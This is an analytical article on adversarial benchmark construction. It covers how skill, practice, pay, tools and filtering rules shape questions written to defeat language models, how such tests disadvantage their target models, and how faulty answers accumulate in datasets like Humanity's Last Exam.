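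The agents did better than people on the bonus questions. The agents' accuracy was more than 20 points higher on 45% of the questions, while people's was more than 20 points higher on only 11%. Both did badly on 18%, and the remaining 26% or so were fairly even. People's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. After the people had seen the agents' answers, the teams got 81.7% right.

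Better models may not explain the whole difference between these figures and the 300–30 match. The models had improved, and those behind the 2025 agents, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date. But the question writers' goals also differed. The 2018 writers wanted questions that people could easily answer by the end, whereas the 2025 writers were also supposed to make their questions difficult for people. The human figure may also be too low, because the first answers earned no points and the players knew that help was coming. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or were not confident in it.

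Some writers also knew the machines well. Jaimie Carlson, who wrote one of the three most adversarial sets, on spatial reasoning, had built the top-ranked AI agent. Developing an agent requires studying its mistakes, which is good practice for writing questions against it.

The organisers added pictures for the next tournament, planned for 27–28 June 2026. The clues could include photographs, maps and diagrams, according to *QANTA 2026*, a notice from TRAILS, an American institute for trustworthy AI. QANTA offered writers $5 for each accepted question and asked for questions adversarial for AI but solvable by expert humans. Because these instructions again favour people, a human lead in 2026 would not by itself show that machines handle pictures worse than text.

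## How much question writers differ in skill

In the 2022 DADC competition, two teams each wrote 100 reading-comprehension questions meant to fool the same model. One team succeeded with 62% of its questions and the other with 45%. If people found both sets equally easy, the gap between people and the model would be 17 points larger on the first team's set.

The DADC Workshop came closer than any other event to directly measuring how much human question writers differ. It kept the model fixed, and it gave teams new passages for the official round so they could not resubmit questions from practice. Questions that fooled the model on the same passage had to have different answers, which made it harder to score repeatedly with one trick.

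Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, describe the entry that finished first with 62%. They ran pilot experiments before the official round, and they recommend a systematic approach based on linguistics. That could mean testing the model on pronouns, then negation, then comparisons, instead of trying whatever comes to mind.

The team that reached 45% describes its work in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. Writers working alone fooled the model with none of their questions in the first session, then with 44%, 50% and finally 61%, almost the winners' rate. Each percentage is based on few questions, but the rise suggests that practice on a particular model can matter as much as the difference between two teams. Larger groups did worse than lone writers, though this may not hold generally, since the winning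 team's paper has twelve authors.

If each question counts as an independent trial, the true difference between the two teams probably lies between 3 and 31 points. Both rates were measured before the organisers' expert checked the questions, so the difference could be smaller or larger among valid questions alone.

### Experts, crowdworkers and time

Crowdworkers have done far worse at a very similar task. For *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions against the model that then ranked first for reading comprehension on Dynabench. The 2022 competition used the best model on the same platform, which may have been the same model or a closely related one. The crowdworkers saw the model's answers and earned a bonus for each confirmed success, but they fooled it with 1.86% of their questions. The two competition teams' rates were 24 and 33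 times as high.

Much of this difference comes from how long the writers spent on each question. The crowdworkers typically spent about a minute per question, and each confirmed success took them about 81 minutes. The team that reached 45% spent about 25 minutes per success, so it was roughly three times as productive per minute as the crowdworkers, rather than 24 times. Its advantage per hour of work would be smaller still if the 25 minutes is clock time and several people shared a session.

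The fooling rate therefore depends on patience as well as skill. Suppose one writer thinks for an hour and submits two questions, one of which fools the model. Another submits 60 questions in the same hour and fools it three times. The first writer's rate is 50% and the second's is 5%, even though the second found three times as many failures.

The checks also differed. The crowdworkers' 1.86% includes only errors that other people confirmed, whereas the teams' rates include every apparent success. A fair comparison would have both kinds of writer write questions for the same model, with the same time limit and the same checkers.

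### Practice and the number of tries

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected items from crowdworkers over three rounds, which might seem a good way to see whether writers improve. Each writer received a passage and an assigned label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither), and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would mislabel. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither".

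After every round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the items collected so far. They also raised the pay. From the second round on, they picked the target model at random from a set at each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of just one. The table gives results for Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in all three rounds.

| Round | Confirmed fooling rate | Average tries | Average time per confirmed item |
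|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The writers' success fell by more than half, even though anyone who stayed for several rounds had more practice and better pay. Practice may still have helped, but the models improved by more, and these rounds can't show how much each change contributed. Nie and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of the model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". A study of writers would have to test that assumption.

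The number of tries also depends on the rules. Writers could make five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in the later ones, so part of the rise in average tries comes from the higher limit. Before checking, about 16.6% of attempts in the second round fooled the model. If every attempt independently had that chance, a writer would succeed at least once on 60% of passages within five tries and on 84% within ten. With the same writers and model, a test builder could therefore get questions that fool the model on many more passages by raising the limit.

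Writers also differ in style, which is separate from skill. Nie and colleagues kept some writers' items out of the training data and used them only for testing. Before training on any adversarial items, RoBERTa, one of the models they tested, scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on the reserved writers' items, so those items were not harder to begin with. After training on items from all three rounds, it scored 53.7% on the whole set but 49.7% on the reserved writers' items. The model had apparently learned habits of the other writers that the reserved writers did not share.

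### Software assistants and pay

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues gave some of their crowdworkers a program that suggested questions. The writer highlighted an answer in the passage, the program proposed a matching question, and the writer could accept it, edit it or ask for another. Because the researchers assigned writers to the different versions at random, differences in the results should come from the tools rather than the writers.

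The clearest comparison involves writers who were not trying to fool a model at all.

| Writers' task | Suggestions shown first | Confirmed fooling rate | Time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | None | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| Ordinary questions | Those the program rated likeliest | 0.62% | 145 minutes |
| Ordinary questions | Those the target model answered worst | 4.02% | 29 minutes |
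| Fool the model | None | 1.86% | 81 minutes |

Suggestions alone made writers faster but no better at producing questions the model failed. When the program started with the questions the target model answered worst, people who had not been told to fool the model did so more than twice as often as people who were trying to, and nearly as quickly as the competition team that needed 25 minutes per success. The program had done much of the searching for them, so their higher fooling rate doesn't show that they were better writers. Bartolo and colleagues report that, across all the settings they tried, assistants could raise the fooling rate more than fivefold.

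Evidence about pay is weaker, because these studies did not vary it on its own. In *Adversarial NLI*, pay rose when the model changed. The preface to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) lists writers' incentives among questions that researchers had explored too little. In the same volume, Jordan Boyd-Graber, who worked on the adversarial quiz questions, says that incentives for expert writers should get people to use the system, encourage interesting questions that humans can answer, and challenge the machine. A bonus for each fooled model rewards only the last, whereas AdvQA's prizes also depended on how well people answered the questions.

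### What changes when writers try to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed. The researchers randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to try to fool a model called BERT, try to fool a model called ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model. Everyone worked from the same pool of short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Writers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

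Kaushik and colleagues then built three matched sets for BERT. If two of a passage's five adversarial questions had fooled BERT, for example, they took those two, two chosen at random from all five, and two chosen at random from the passage's ordinary questions. The random adversarial set shows what people write when they try to fool BERT, whether or not they succeed.

| First word of the question | Ordinary | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, fooled BERT |
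|---|---|---|---|
| What | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Who | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| When | 13% | 9% | 4% |

Writers who tried to fool BERT asked fewer questions about people and dates, even counting the questions that failed to fool it. BERT was probably good at such questions, so writers who saw it answer them correctly had a reason to try something else. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then reduced the share about people and dates further. For "when" questions, nearly half of the total fall occurred before this selection.

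Numerical reasoning also became more common when people wrote against BERT. In samples of 100 questions, it appeared in 7 ordinary questions, 18 random adversarial ones and 11 of those that had fooled BERT. The group writing against ELECTRA showed no such increase, with corresponding counts of 10, 9 and 8. These writers may have learned that numerical questions were less useful for fooling the model, although with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

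Trying to fool BERT changed the questions' subjects much more than their difficulty. BERT gave exactly the marked answer to 32.5% of the ordinary questions, 29.6% of a random sample of the adversarial questions, and none of those selected because they had fooled it. So the writers' efforts lowered its score by about three points, and selection lowered it by another thirty. The three-point drop may overstate the effect of the writers' efforts, because passages on which the adversarial writers had succeeded often contributed more questions to the sets.

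The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the instruction, because the adversarial writers also saw BERT's answers and could earn a bonus. Either could have changed what they wrote.

Selection therefore produced nearly all of the difficulty of crowdworkers' questions, but this may not be true for experts. In the experiment with software assistants, crowdworkers raised their confirmed fooling rate from 0.63% to 1.86% by trying to fool the model, a gain of about one percentage point. The competition teams reached 45% and 62% against what was probably a similar model. If even half of their successes were valid, the writers' skill and patience made a large difference before anyone selected a question.

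### Models as question writers

Language models can also write the questions, which lets researchers repeat the same writing task thousands of times. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models question one another over 3,600 rounds. In each match, one model wrote ten questions for another, one at a time, and saw how its opponent had done on the earlier ones. It also had to supply an answer to each question and a way to verify that answer. Three other models judged each question before the opponent saw it, and rejected it if any of them objected. If the question passed, the opponent answered it and the judges decided by majority whether the answer was right.

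A questioner lost a point for a rejected question and gained up to one point for a valid question that its opponent failed. The first two successes in a subject earned full credit, and later ones earned less, except in the last two rounds. This scoring rewarded searching broadly for weaknesses over using the same one repeatedly. Chen and colleagues scored each model's answers separately, as the share of valid questions it got right. The table shows six of the ten models.

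| Model | Valid questions answered correctly | Own questions that opponents failed | Own questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.7% | 3.1% | 20.8% |

The best questioner, GPT-5.5, exposed failures more than seven times as often as the worst, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A small part of this difference arises because no model questioned itself, so GPT-5.5 never faced the strongest answerer and Flash-Lite never faced the weakest. On average, GPT-5.5's opponents failed 13.0% of the valid questions they received from all questioners, 1.4 times the 9.3% for Flash-Lite's opponents. Most of the sevenfold difference must therefore have another source.

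A model's skill at answering questions does not fully explain how many failures it exposes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered almost equally well, but Gemini-3.1-Pro exposed nearly four times as many failures. GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning turned off and got a third of its questions wrong, still exposed slightly more failures than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth at answering questions but last at writing them, mainly because the judges rejected so many of its questions. Chen and colleagues read the models' rejected questions and found calculations that contradicted the stated answer, proofs that did not support it, and programming questions whose answer depended on an unspecified version of the language. Sometimes a model detected a flaw while checking its answer and corrected the reasoning, but left the faulty question unchanged.

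The ten models' ranking as questioners correlates with their ranking as answerers at 0.758, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.25 and 0.94. The questioner ranking combines finding weaknesses with avoiding rejection. If the models are ranked only by how often their opponents failed, the correlation falls to about 0.61.

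Chen and colleagues also ran a tournament with milder instructions, which left out the language about attacking weaknesses. Questioners were more likely to stay in a subject after a success (35.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% under the original instructions), but opponents failed about as many questions (8.0%, compared with 7.4%). As with Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers, the wording of the task changed what questioners asked about more than how often they succeeded.

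### The writer's share and the answerer's share

When a model fails a question, the cause may be a clever questioner, a weak answerer or both. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weakness found by one questioner would reappear. Every questioner played four games against every answerer. The first two games showed which of six broad subjects, such as logic or natural science, the answerer had failed in. The last two games had new questions in those subjects and in subjects where the answerer had not failed.

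| Who asks the new questions | Failure rate where the answerer had failed before | Failure rate where it had not |
|---|---|---|
| The same questioner | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| A different questioner | 18.3% | 3.6% |

In the second row, which is the important one, the failure rate against a different questioner was five times as high in subjects with an earlier failure. If the earlier failures had depended entirely on the first questioner's tricks, they should not have predicted failures against someone else. Much of what the first questioner found must therefore be a lasting property of the answerer or the subject.

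The odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are 6.0 times as high after an earlier failure, whether the questioner is the same or different. In both columns, the odds are twice as high when the questioner is the same. These ratios alone don't establish that the answerer's weakness accounts for a factor of six and the questioner for a factor of two.

The right-hand column is a reason to doubt this. In those subjects the questioner had not found a weakness to return to, but the failure rate with the same questioner was still about double. The doubling therefore can't come only from knowing where an opponent is weak. The two rows may differ in their mix of questioners, answerers and subjects.

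The questioners also chose their own subjects. After a success, they stayed in the same subject for the next question 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. Strong questioners have more successes to follow up, so they supply more of the questions in subjects with known failures. When returning to such a subject within a match, GPT-5.5 succeeded with 14 of 25 questions, while the other nine models together succeeded with 23 of 100. GPT-5.5's sample is small, but it suggests that the success of a follow-up question still depends heavily on which model asks it.

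The factor of six has a similar problem, because it may reflect the answerers' general ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite produced more than half of all the failures. If, in every subject, these two failed a third of questions and the other eight models failed 4%, the cases where a model had already failed in a subject would mostly involve the two weak models. New questions in those cases would then have a high failure rate, even though no model was particularly weak in any subject. Some subjects are also harder for everyone. When Chen and colleagues held a separate tournament for each subject, opponents failed 12.4% of the questions in mathematics but only 1.4% in the humanities and social sciences.

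Even two different questioners are not fully independent, because several of the ten models came from the same company, and models trained on similar text may write similar questions. The judges were also models, and no human expert systematically checked their decisions. If the judges repeatedly approved wrong answers in a difficult subject, a model that answered correctly would appear to have a recurring weakness there.

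A cleaner estimate would require researchers to choose the subjects at random and have every questioner write for every answerer in each subject. They could then compare questioners on the same answerer and subject, and include a term for the questioner in a statistical model of the results. Researchers would need to test human writers with the same design, giving them equal time and practice, to determine how much of the 17-point gap between the two competition teams was due to skill.

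## How a test disadvantages the model its writers practised on

A writer who can fool one model may be good at writing hard questions in general, or may only know that model's weaknesses. Both kinds of writer succeed against that model, so how often they fool it doesn't show which kind they are. Researchers can tell them apart by giving the same questions to a model the writer never saw.

Suppose Maya and Jonas each write 100 questions that people can answer and the target model can't. A second model, as good as the target on ordinary questions, gets 85% of Maya's questions right but only 20% of Jonas's. Maya has mostly found weaknesses specific to the target, while Jonas has found weaknesses that both models share. Jonas's questions show more transfer, which is the degree to which questions that defeat the target also defeat other models.

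High transfer can also arise because two models learned from similar text and share quirks, so the second model should differ from the target as much as possible. The target also needs to attempt the questions again, since its first score is zero by design. If it then gets 30% and the second model gets 60%, and both get 90% on ordinary questions, the questions' general difficulty accounts for a 30-point drop in both scores. The target's further 30-point drop comes from the writers having practised on it.

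### Filtering with eighteen models

Phang and colleagues measured this price by filtering the same questions with one model after another. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which removes questions that are easy for a chosen model:

1. The chosen model, after a little training on the task, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. A program trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of a separate training set. Each learns to predict answers from the numbers alone.
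3. The program removes every test question that at least 48 of the 64 classifiers get right.
4. It also removes the most predictable training questions, trains new classifiers on the rest, and repeats the process until few are left to remove.

If simple classifiers can read the answer off BERT's numbers, for example, the question is probably easy for BERT.

Phang and colleagues ran the filter with 18 models on four collections of questions. MNLI and SNLI contain questions about whether one statement follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. The researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered test.

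Filtering a test with a stronger model generally made it harder for all models, not only the one used as the filter. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered by the strongest model, where guessing would give about 33%.

The rankings, however, depended on which model did the filtering. Part of this may be noise, because after strong filtering of MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, and neighbours in the ranking were on average only 0.6 points apart. On the two common-sense collections, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order kept changing.

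When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same base model, it fell several places in the ranking unless it was already at or near the bottom, and none of these models rose. Noise can't explain this, because random changes should have moved some of the weaker models up.

The tested model and the filtering model started from the same base, which had learned general patterns from large amounts of text, but were then trained separately on the task. The disadvantage must have come from what they had in common, so a company could not escape it just by retraining the same base model.

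### Questions that people wrote

AFLite involves no writers, so Phang and colleagues turned to *Adversarial NLI* for questions written by people. Its writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. The researchers trained their models only on ordinary questions. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored about as well as guessing. The largest versions of a model called DeBERTa did better, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance.

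If questions are too hard for a model, it has to guess, and with three equally common labels it will be right a third of the time. A much lower score means that the questions lead it to particular wrong answers. Writers look for such questions when they can see a model's replies.

In the results Nie and colleagues report, BERT and RoBERTa, again trained only on ordinary questions, swap ranks when the question writers' target changes from one model to the other.

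| Model | Ordinary questions (MNLI) | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa is the better model on ordinary questions, but it scores lower than BERT on both rounds written against RoBERTa. The gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that. The passages and the writers' pay also changed between rounds, but both models were tested on the same questions within each round, so these changes can hardly explain the reversal. BERT's scores in the later rounds are also slightly below what random guessing would give, which suggests that BERT and RoBERTa chose some of the same wrong answers.

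Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about human writing. Collecting questions from people is expensive, so few collections exist, and only two of the 18 models had been targets for human writers. Neither was among the strongest filtering models, which had distorted the rankings most. The study therefore shows that AFLite puts the target at a disadvantage and finds signs that human writing does too, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage usually is.

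*Beat the AI* helps to show what else writers learn, because its writers did the same task against three target models. Their instructions advised them to avoid words from the passage. The longest run of words that a question shared with the passage averaged 3.0 words in ordinary questions, 2.2 in questions written against the weakest target and 2.0 in those written against the strongest. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions with less overlap were harder for all three models, so avoiding the passage's words is a general skill that a writer could take from one target to the next.

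Bartolo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa again on adversarial questions, then tested it on different ones that it could not answer after ordinary training. It scored 39.9% when the new training questions came from writers working against BiDAF, the weakest target, and 41.0% when they came from writers working against RoBERTa itself. The scores were close, so the writers had probably found many weaknesses that the two models shared.

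### Why transfer can run in one direction

In the quiz experiments, questions written to defeat the search system also defeated the neural networks, including one that writers had never targeted. Wallace and colleagues found that questions written to defeat a neural network were hard for neural networks but had little effect on the search system.

The likely reason is that the two targets led writers to make different changes. A search system depends on particular words, especially names, so writers working against it removed names, which took those clues away from every other machine too. In ordinary questions, 46% of the names had already appeared in training questions with the same answer. The figure fell to 35% in questions written against the search system but only to 44% in those written against the network.

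A neural network could also fail because of something the writer added. One network recognised Tiananmen Square from a clue about the *World Economic Herald*, a Chinese newspaper. It no longer did so after the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. The search system mostly ignored such unfamiliar clues, so it could still use the newspaper's name.

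A writer who fooled the network with distractions and one who fooled the search system by removing names could have the same fooling rate. But only the second would have written questions that are hard for both kinds of machine. So the target affects the kind of skill a writer practises.

### A filter that one model passes and another doesn't

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered a Ukrainian judicial exam for a different purpose. Each of its 11,990 questions has four possible answers, and some questions can be answered from the options alone. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. A reader who knows the civil code can pick out "perform minor everyday transactions" because the similar option, "perform various everyday transactions", is not a legal phrase.

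To remove such questions, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, eight times in random orders, and discarded every question it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 questions. Haiku's average score without seeing the questions was 38.3% before the filtering and 20.4% on the remaining questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so Haiku, at least, could no longer identify the answers from the options alone.

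Ovcharov then tested 18 other models in the same way. Some tend to choose a particular answer position; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered A 92% of the time. The table therefore also gives each model's score minus what it would earn from this tendency alone.

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Score minus position habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | +24.0 points |
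| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | +10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | −4.3 points |

The other 14 models gained at most 3.1 points from the options. On the questions that Haiku's filter had removed, eleven of the twelve models tested scored between 52% and 79%. Nearly all of these models could often guess the answers that Haiku could guess. Some of the strongest could also guess answers that Haiku couldn't, which a builder who had checked only Haiku would have missed.

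Haiku's special disadvantage was also limited to the task Ovcharov had used for filtering, which was guessing from the options alone. With the question visible, Haiku scored 23 points lower on a sample of the kept questions than on a sample of the discarded ones. The other twelve models' scores dropped by between zero and 28 points, so Haiku's drop was not unusual. Ovcharov tested no lawyers, so the study can't show how well people would guess.

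### When the target defines the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a model can do well on an adversarial test by making different mistakes from the target, not necessarily fewer. Builders keep only the questions the target fails, so they never test a rival on the questions that only the rival gets wrong. The table applies this to a set of 1,000 questions and a test made of the 100 that the target fails.

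| Answerer | Wrong answers in the whole field | Wrong answers shared with the target | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Person | 100 | 10 | 90% |

Model C makes half as many mistakes as any of the others, but B and the person outscore it by 40 points because their mistakes are unlike the target's. Bowman and Dahl warn that this gives developers a reason to build models that differ from the target without being better. For example, developers could train a new model on text the target had never seen, so that the two would share fewer errors.

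The target also determines which skills the test covers. If the target handles negation well, few questions about negation will make it into the test, and a rival that is bad at negation will not lose marks for it. Bowman later complained that this lets the target "define the test distribution", meaning the mix of questions.

Bowman and Dahl do accept adversarial competitions in which writers attack each of several models and researchers compare how hard it is to find valid failures. Bartolo and colleagues' experiment came close to this and gave sensible results, with writers beating a model less often the better it did on ordinary questions (77.5% for BiDAF, 90.3% for BERT and 93.6% for RoBERTa).

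### Does it help to rotate or combine targets?

Kiela and colleagues, who designed Dynabench, expected this objection. They replied that if the questions depend too much on one target model, test builders can use many models with different architectures (internal designs), each in several versions. They had begun a fourth round of *Adversarial NLI* with two architectures. To the question of how to account for models that are not yet targets, they answered, "Obviously, we can't", but they argued that a mixed group is a reasonable substitute as long as its members are good at the task.

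The second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* tested a weak form of this idea. Nie and colleagues rotated their target models at random, but according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), the targets all had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values. The targets still scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, and Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses of the whole class of models. Rotating near-copies may prevent writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy, but it does little to stop them from exploiting weaknesses that all the copies share.

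Combining different models works better, at least in filtering. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with one model left out, tested that model on the questions the other six had selected, and reported the results for six of the seven models. These six kept their order from the full set, except that two with almost equal scores swapped places. The four middling models scored within three points of the average of the models that had done the filtering.

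Their figures also show how much a model's score falls when it joins the filter. Without gemma-4-31B, the filter keeps the 1,633 questions that at least one of the other six models missed, and gemma-4-31B gets 61.3% of them right. If gemma-4-31B joins, the filter also keeps the 63 questions that only that model missed, and its score falls to 59.0%. By the same calculation, the other six models lose between 0.8 and 6.0 points. These drops are far smaller than under a filter that keeps only the questions one model missed, where that model's score falls to zero.

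The disadvantage was small only because the rule was lenient. Huang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of the seven models failed it, so 64% of the original questions stayed, including many that most of the models could answer. If they had kept only the questions that all seven failed, each of those models would have scored zero.

*MMGist* (2026) also found stable rankings. Its builders cut 23,250 questions involving pictures down to 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Unlike Phang and colleagues' strongest filters, this selection left the models well spread out. The gap between the five best and five worst grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points, so small chance differences in scores were less likely to reorder them.

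A high correlation between rankings can hide a disadvantage to a single target model. If one of 27 models falls five places and the five below it each rise by one, the correlation is still 0.99. To detect the disadvantage, researchers have to check the target's own change in rank, as Phang and colleagues did.

### Combined targets in human writing

In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five models, each from a different company, solved it before submission. On the final collection, GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in a single run, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15, Claude Opus 4.7 13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10 and Grok 4.3 6.

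The rule did little to select directly for questions that the strongest model would fail. If DeepSeek and Grok both failed a question, it qualified even if the other three models solved it. If those two had failed every question, GPT-5.5 could have scored 100%. A rule that counts failures can therefore make the results of the weakest models determine which questions qualify.

Many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, even when the questions already qualified. A writer who does this is usually trying to defeat whichever model still answers correctly, which in Leipzig was most often GPT-5.5. The questions may therefore have been aimed more at that one model than at the group of five, although Stump and colleagues don't report which replies led to which changes.

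A later retest suggests that any special disadvantage from unlucky runs was small. Surge AI, an outside company, put every question to three of the models 20 times. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44% in the original single run to 52%, Gemini's from 15% to 20% and Claude's from 13% to 15%. Slight improvements are expected after selection, and the models kept their order. But a retest can't detect a lasting weakness that contributors had learned to exploit. Finding one would require comparing the same models on similar mathematics questions that nobody had revised in response to their answers.

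So the defenders' reply is partly right. Using different models and a lenient rule can greatly reduce the disadvantage of any one target, but using several copies of one model cannot. There is much less evidence for human writers than for filters.

Even if filtering questions against a group of models ranks those models fairly, it still disadvantages them in comparisons with people, because the group contains only models. Suppose seven models and a person each answer 90% of the questions in a field correctly, and their errors are all independent. If builders keep every question that at least one model missed, they keep about 52% of the questions. Each model then scores about 81% on the test, while the person still scores 90%. This nine-point gap comes entirely from selection, though it is smaller than the 90-point gap with a single target model. If the group also included seven equally able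 people whose errors were independent, and builders kept every question that any member missed, they would keep about 77% of the questions, and every member would score about 87%.

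## Faulty and ambiguous questions that pass as difficult ones

Adding more models to a filter can't keep out questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly counts as wrong. If a writer records Sydney as the capital of Australia, models that answer Canberra count as wrong, so the question passes whether the filter uses one model or seven. The question then appears to reveal a weakness that all the models share.

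A question can also be faulty because it has two defensible answers and the writer accepts only one, or because it leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. Models sometimes give the expected answer to such a question, but a sensible reply can still be marked wrong.

### How a few bad submissions fill a test

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) are faulty, and the model fails all 50. It also fails 190 (20%) of the 950 valid questions. A filter that keeps only the questions the model fails would keep 240, and about 21% of those would be faulty before anyone reviews them.

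If f is the faulty share of the submissions and p is the chance that the model fails a valid question, the faulty share of the kept questions is f / (f + (1 − f) × p), because all the faulty questions are kept but only the valid ones that the model fails. A stronger model fails fewer valid questions, so a larger share of the kept questions is faulty.

| Valid questions the model fails | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Faulty share of those kept |
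|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 5% | 98 | 51% |
| 1% | 60 | 84% |

Removing the easy questions from an existing test also raises the share of faulty ones. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, uses a hard version that leaves out the 30 questions that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. A question with a wrong official answer would almost never be among those 30. If four of the 70 were faulty and all four remained, their share would rise from 6% to 10%.

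The same arithmetic can make a careless writer look skilled. Suppose Ines and Tom each submit 100 questions. Two of Ines's are faulty, and the model fails 20 of her valid ones. Tom submits 30 faulty questions, and the model fails only 7 of his valid ones. Without a check, Tom appears to fool the model 37 times and Ines 22 times. If checkers catch half of the faulty questions, Tom still leads by 22 to 21, although Ines found nearly three times as many real failures. If they catch 90%, Tom's count falls to 10, about half of Ines's.

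### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. Each contributor supplied a question, a short answer and a detailed solution. A program then gave the question to six models, or to four if the question included an image. A question that required an exact answer advanced only if every model answered it incorrectly.

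*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the makers' paper, describes the steps that followed, and Scale AI's page *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the final cut.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to write a question | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that passed the check against models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | About 6,000 |
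| Public questions at first | 2,700 |
| Public questions in the final version | 2,500 |

That makes about 28 attempts for each public question, though many were probably revisions of the same question, and the makers also kept a private set.

Every reviewer had a graduate degree. In the first round of review, one to three reviewers commented on each question and helped its author improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the benchmark's makers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, because many questions were too specialised, and that reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines. The earlier check against AI models could not distinguish a question whose supplied answer was wrong from one that was hard, and the human review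 was not designed to do so reliably.

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers chose the winners, so a question with an obvious mistake would have earned nothing, but a faulty question could earn as much as a difficult one if both the models and the reviewers missed the mistake.

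A small share of faulty questions at the start could have become a much larger share of the exam. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had been faulty and all of those had got past the models, they would have made up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or about 16%. If the reviewers had then rejected sound and faulty questions at the same rate, about 16% of the finished exam would also have been faulty.

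### How many official answers are wrong?

The makers' own estimate is close to that. Before release, they had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, and discussed each suspected error with the students and the question's author until they agreed. They then removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the exam. One warning sign was a low acceptance rate for an author's submissions, which might help identify a writer like Tom. A second audit of 200 questions gave an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 21%.

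After the release, the makers paid the public to report errors until March 2025. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of the removed questions with others held in reserve.

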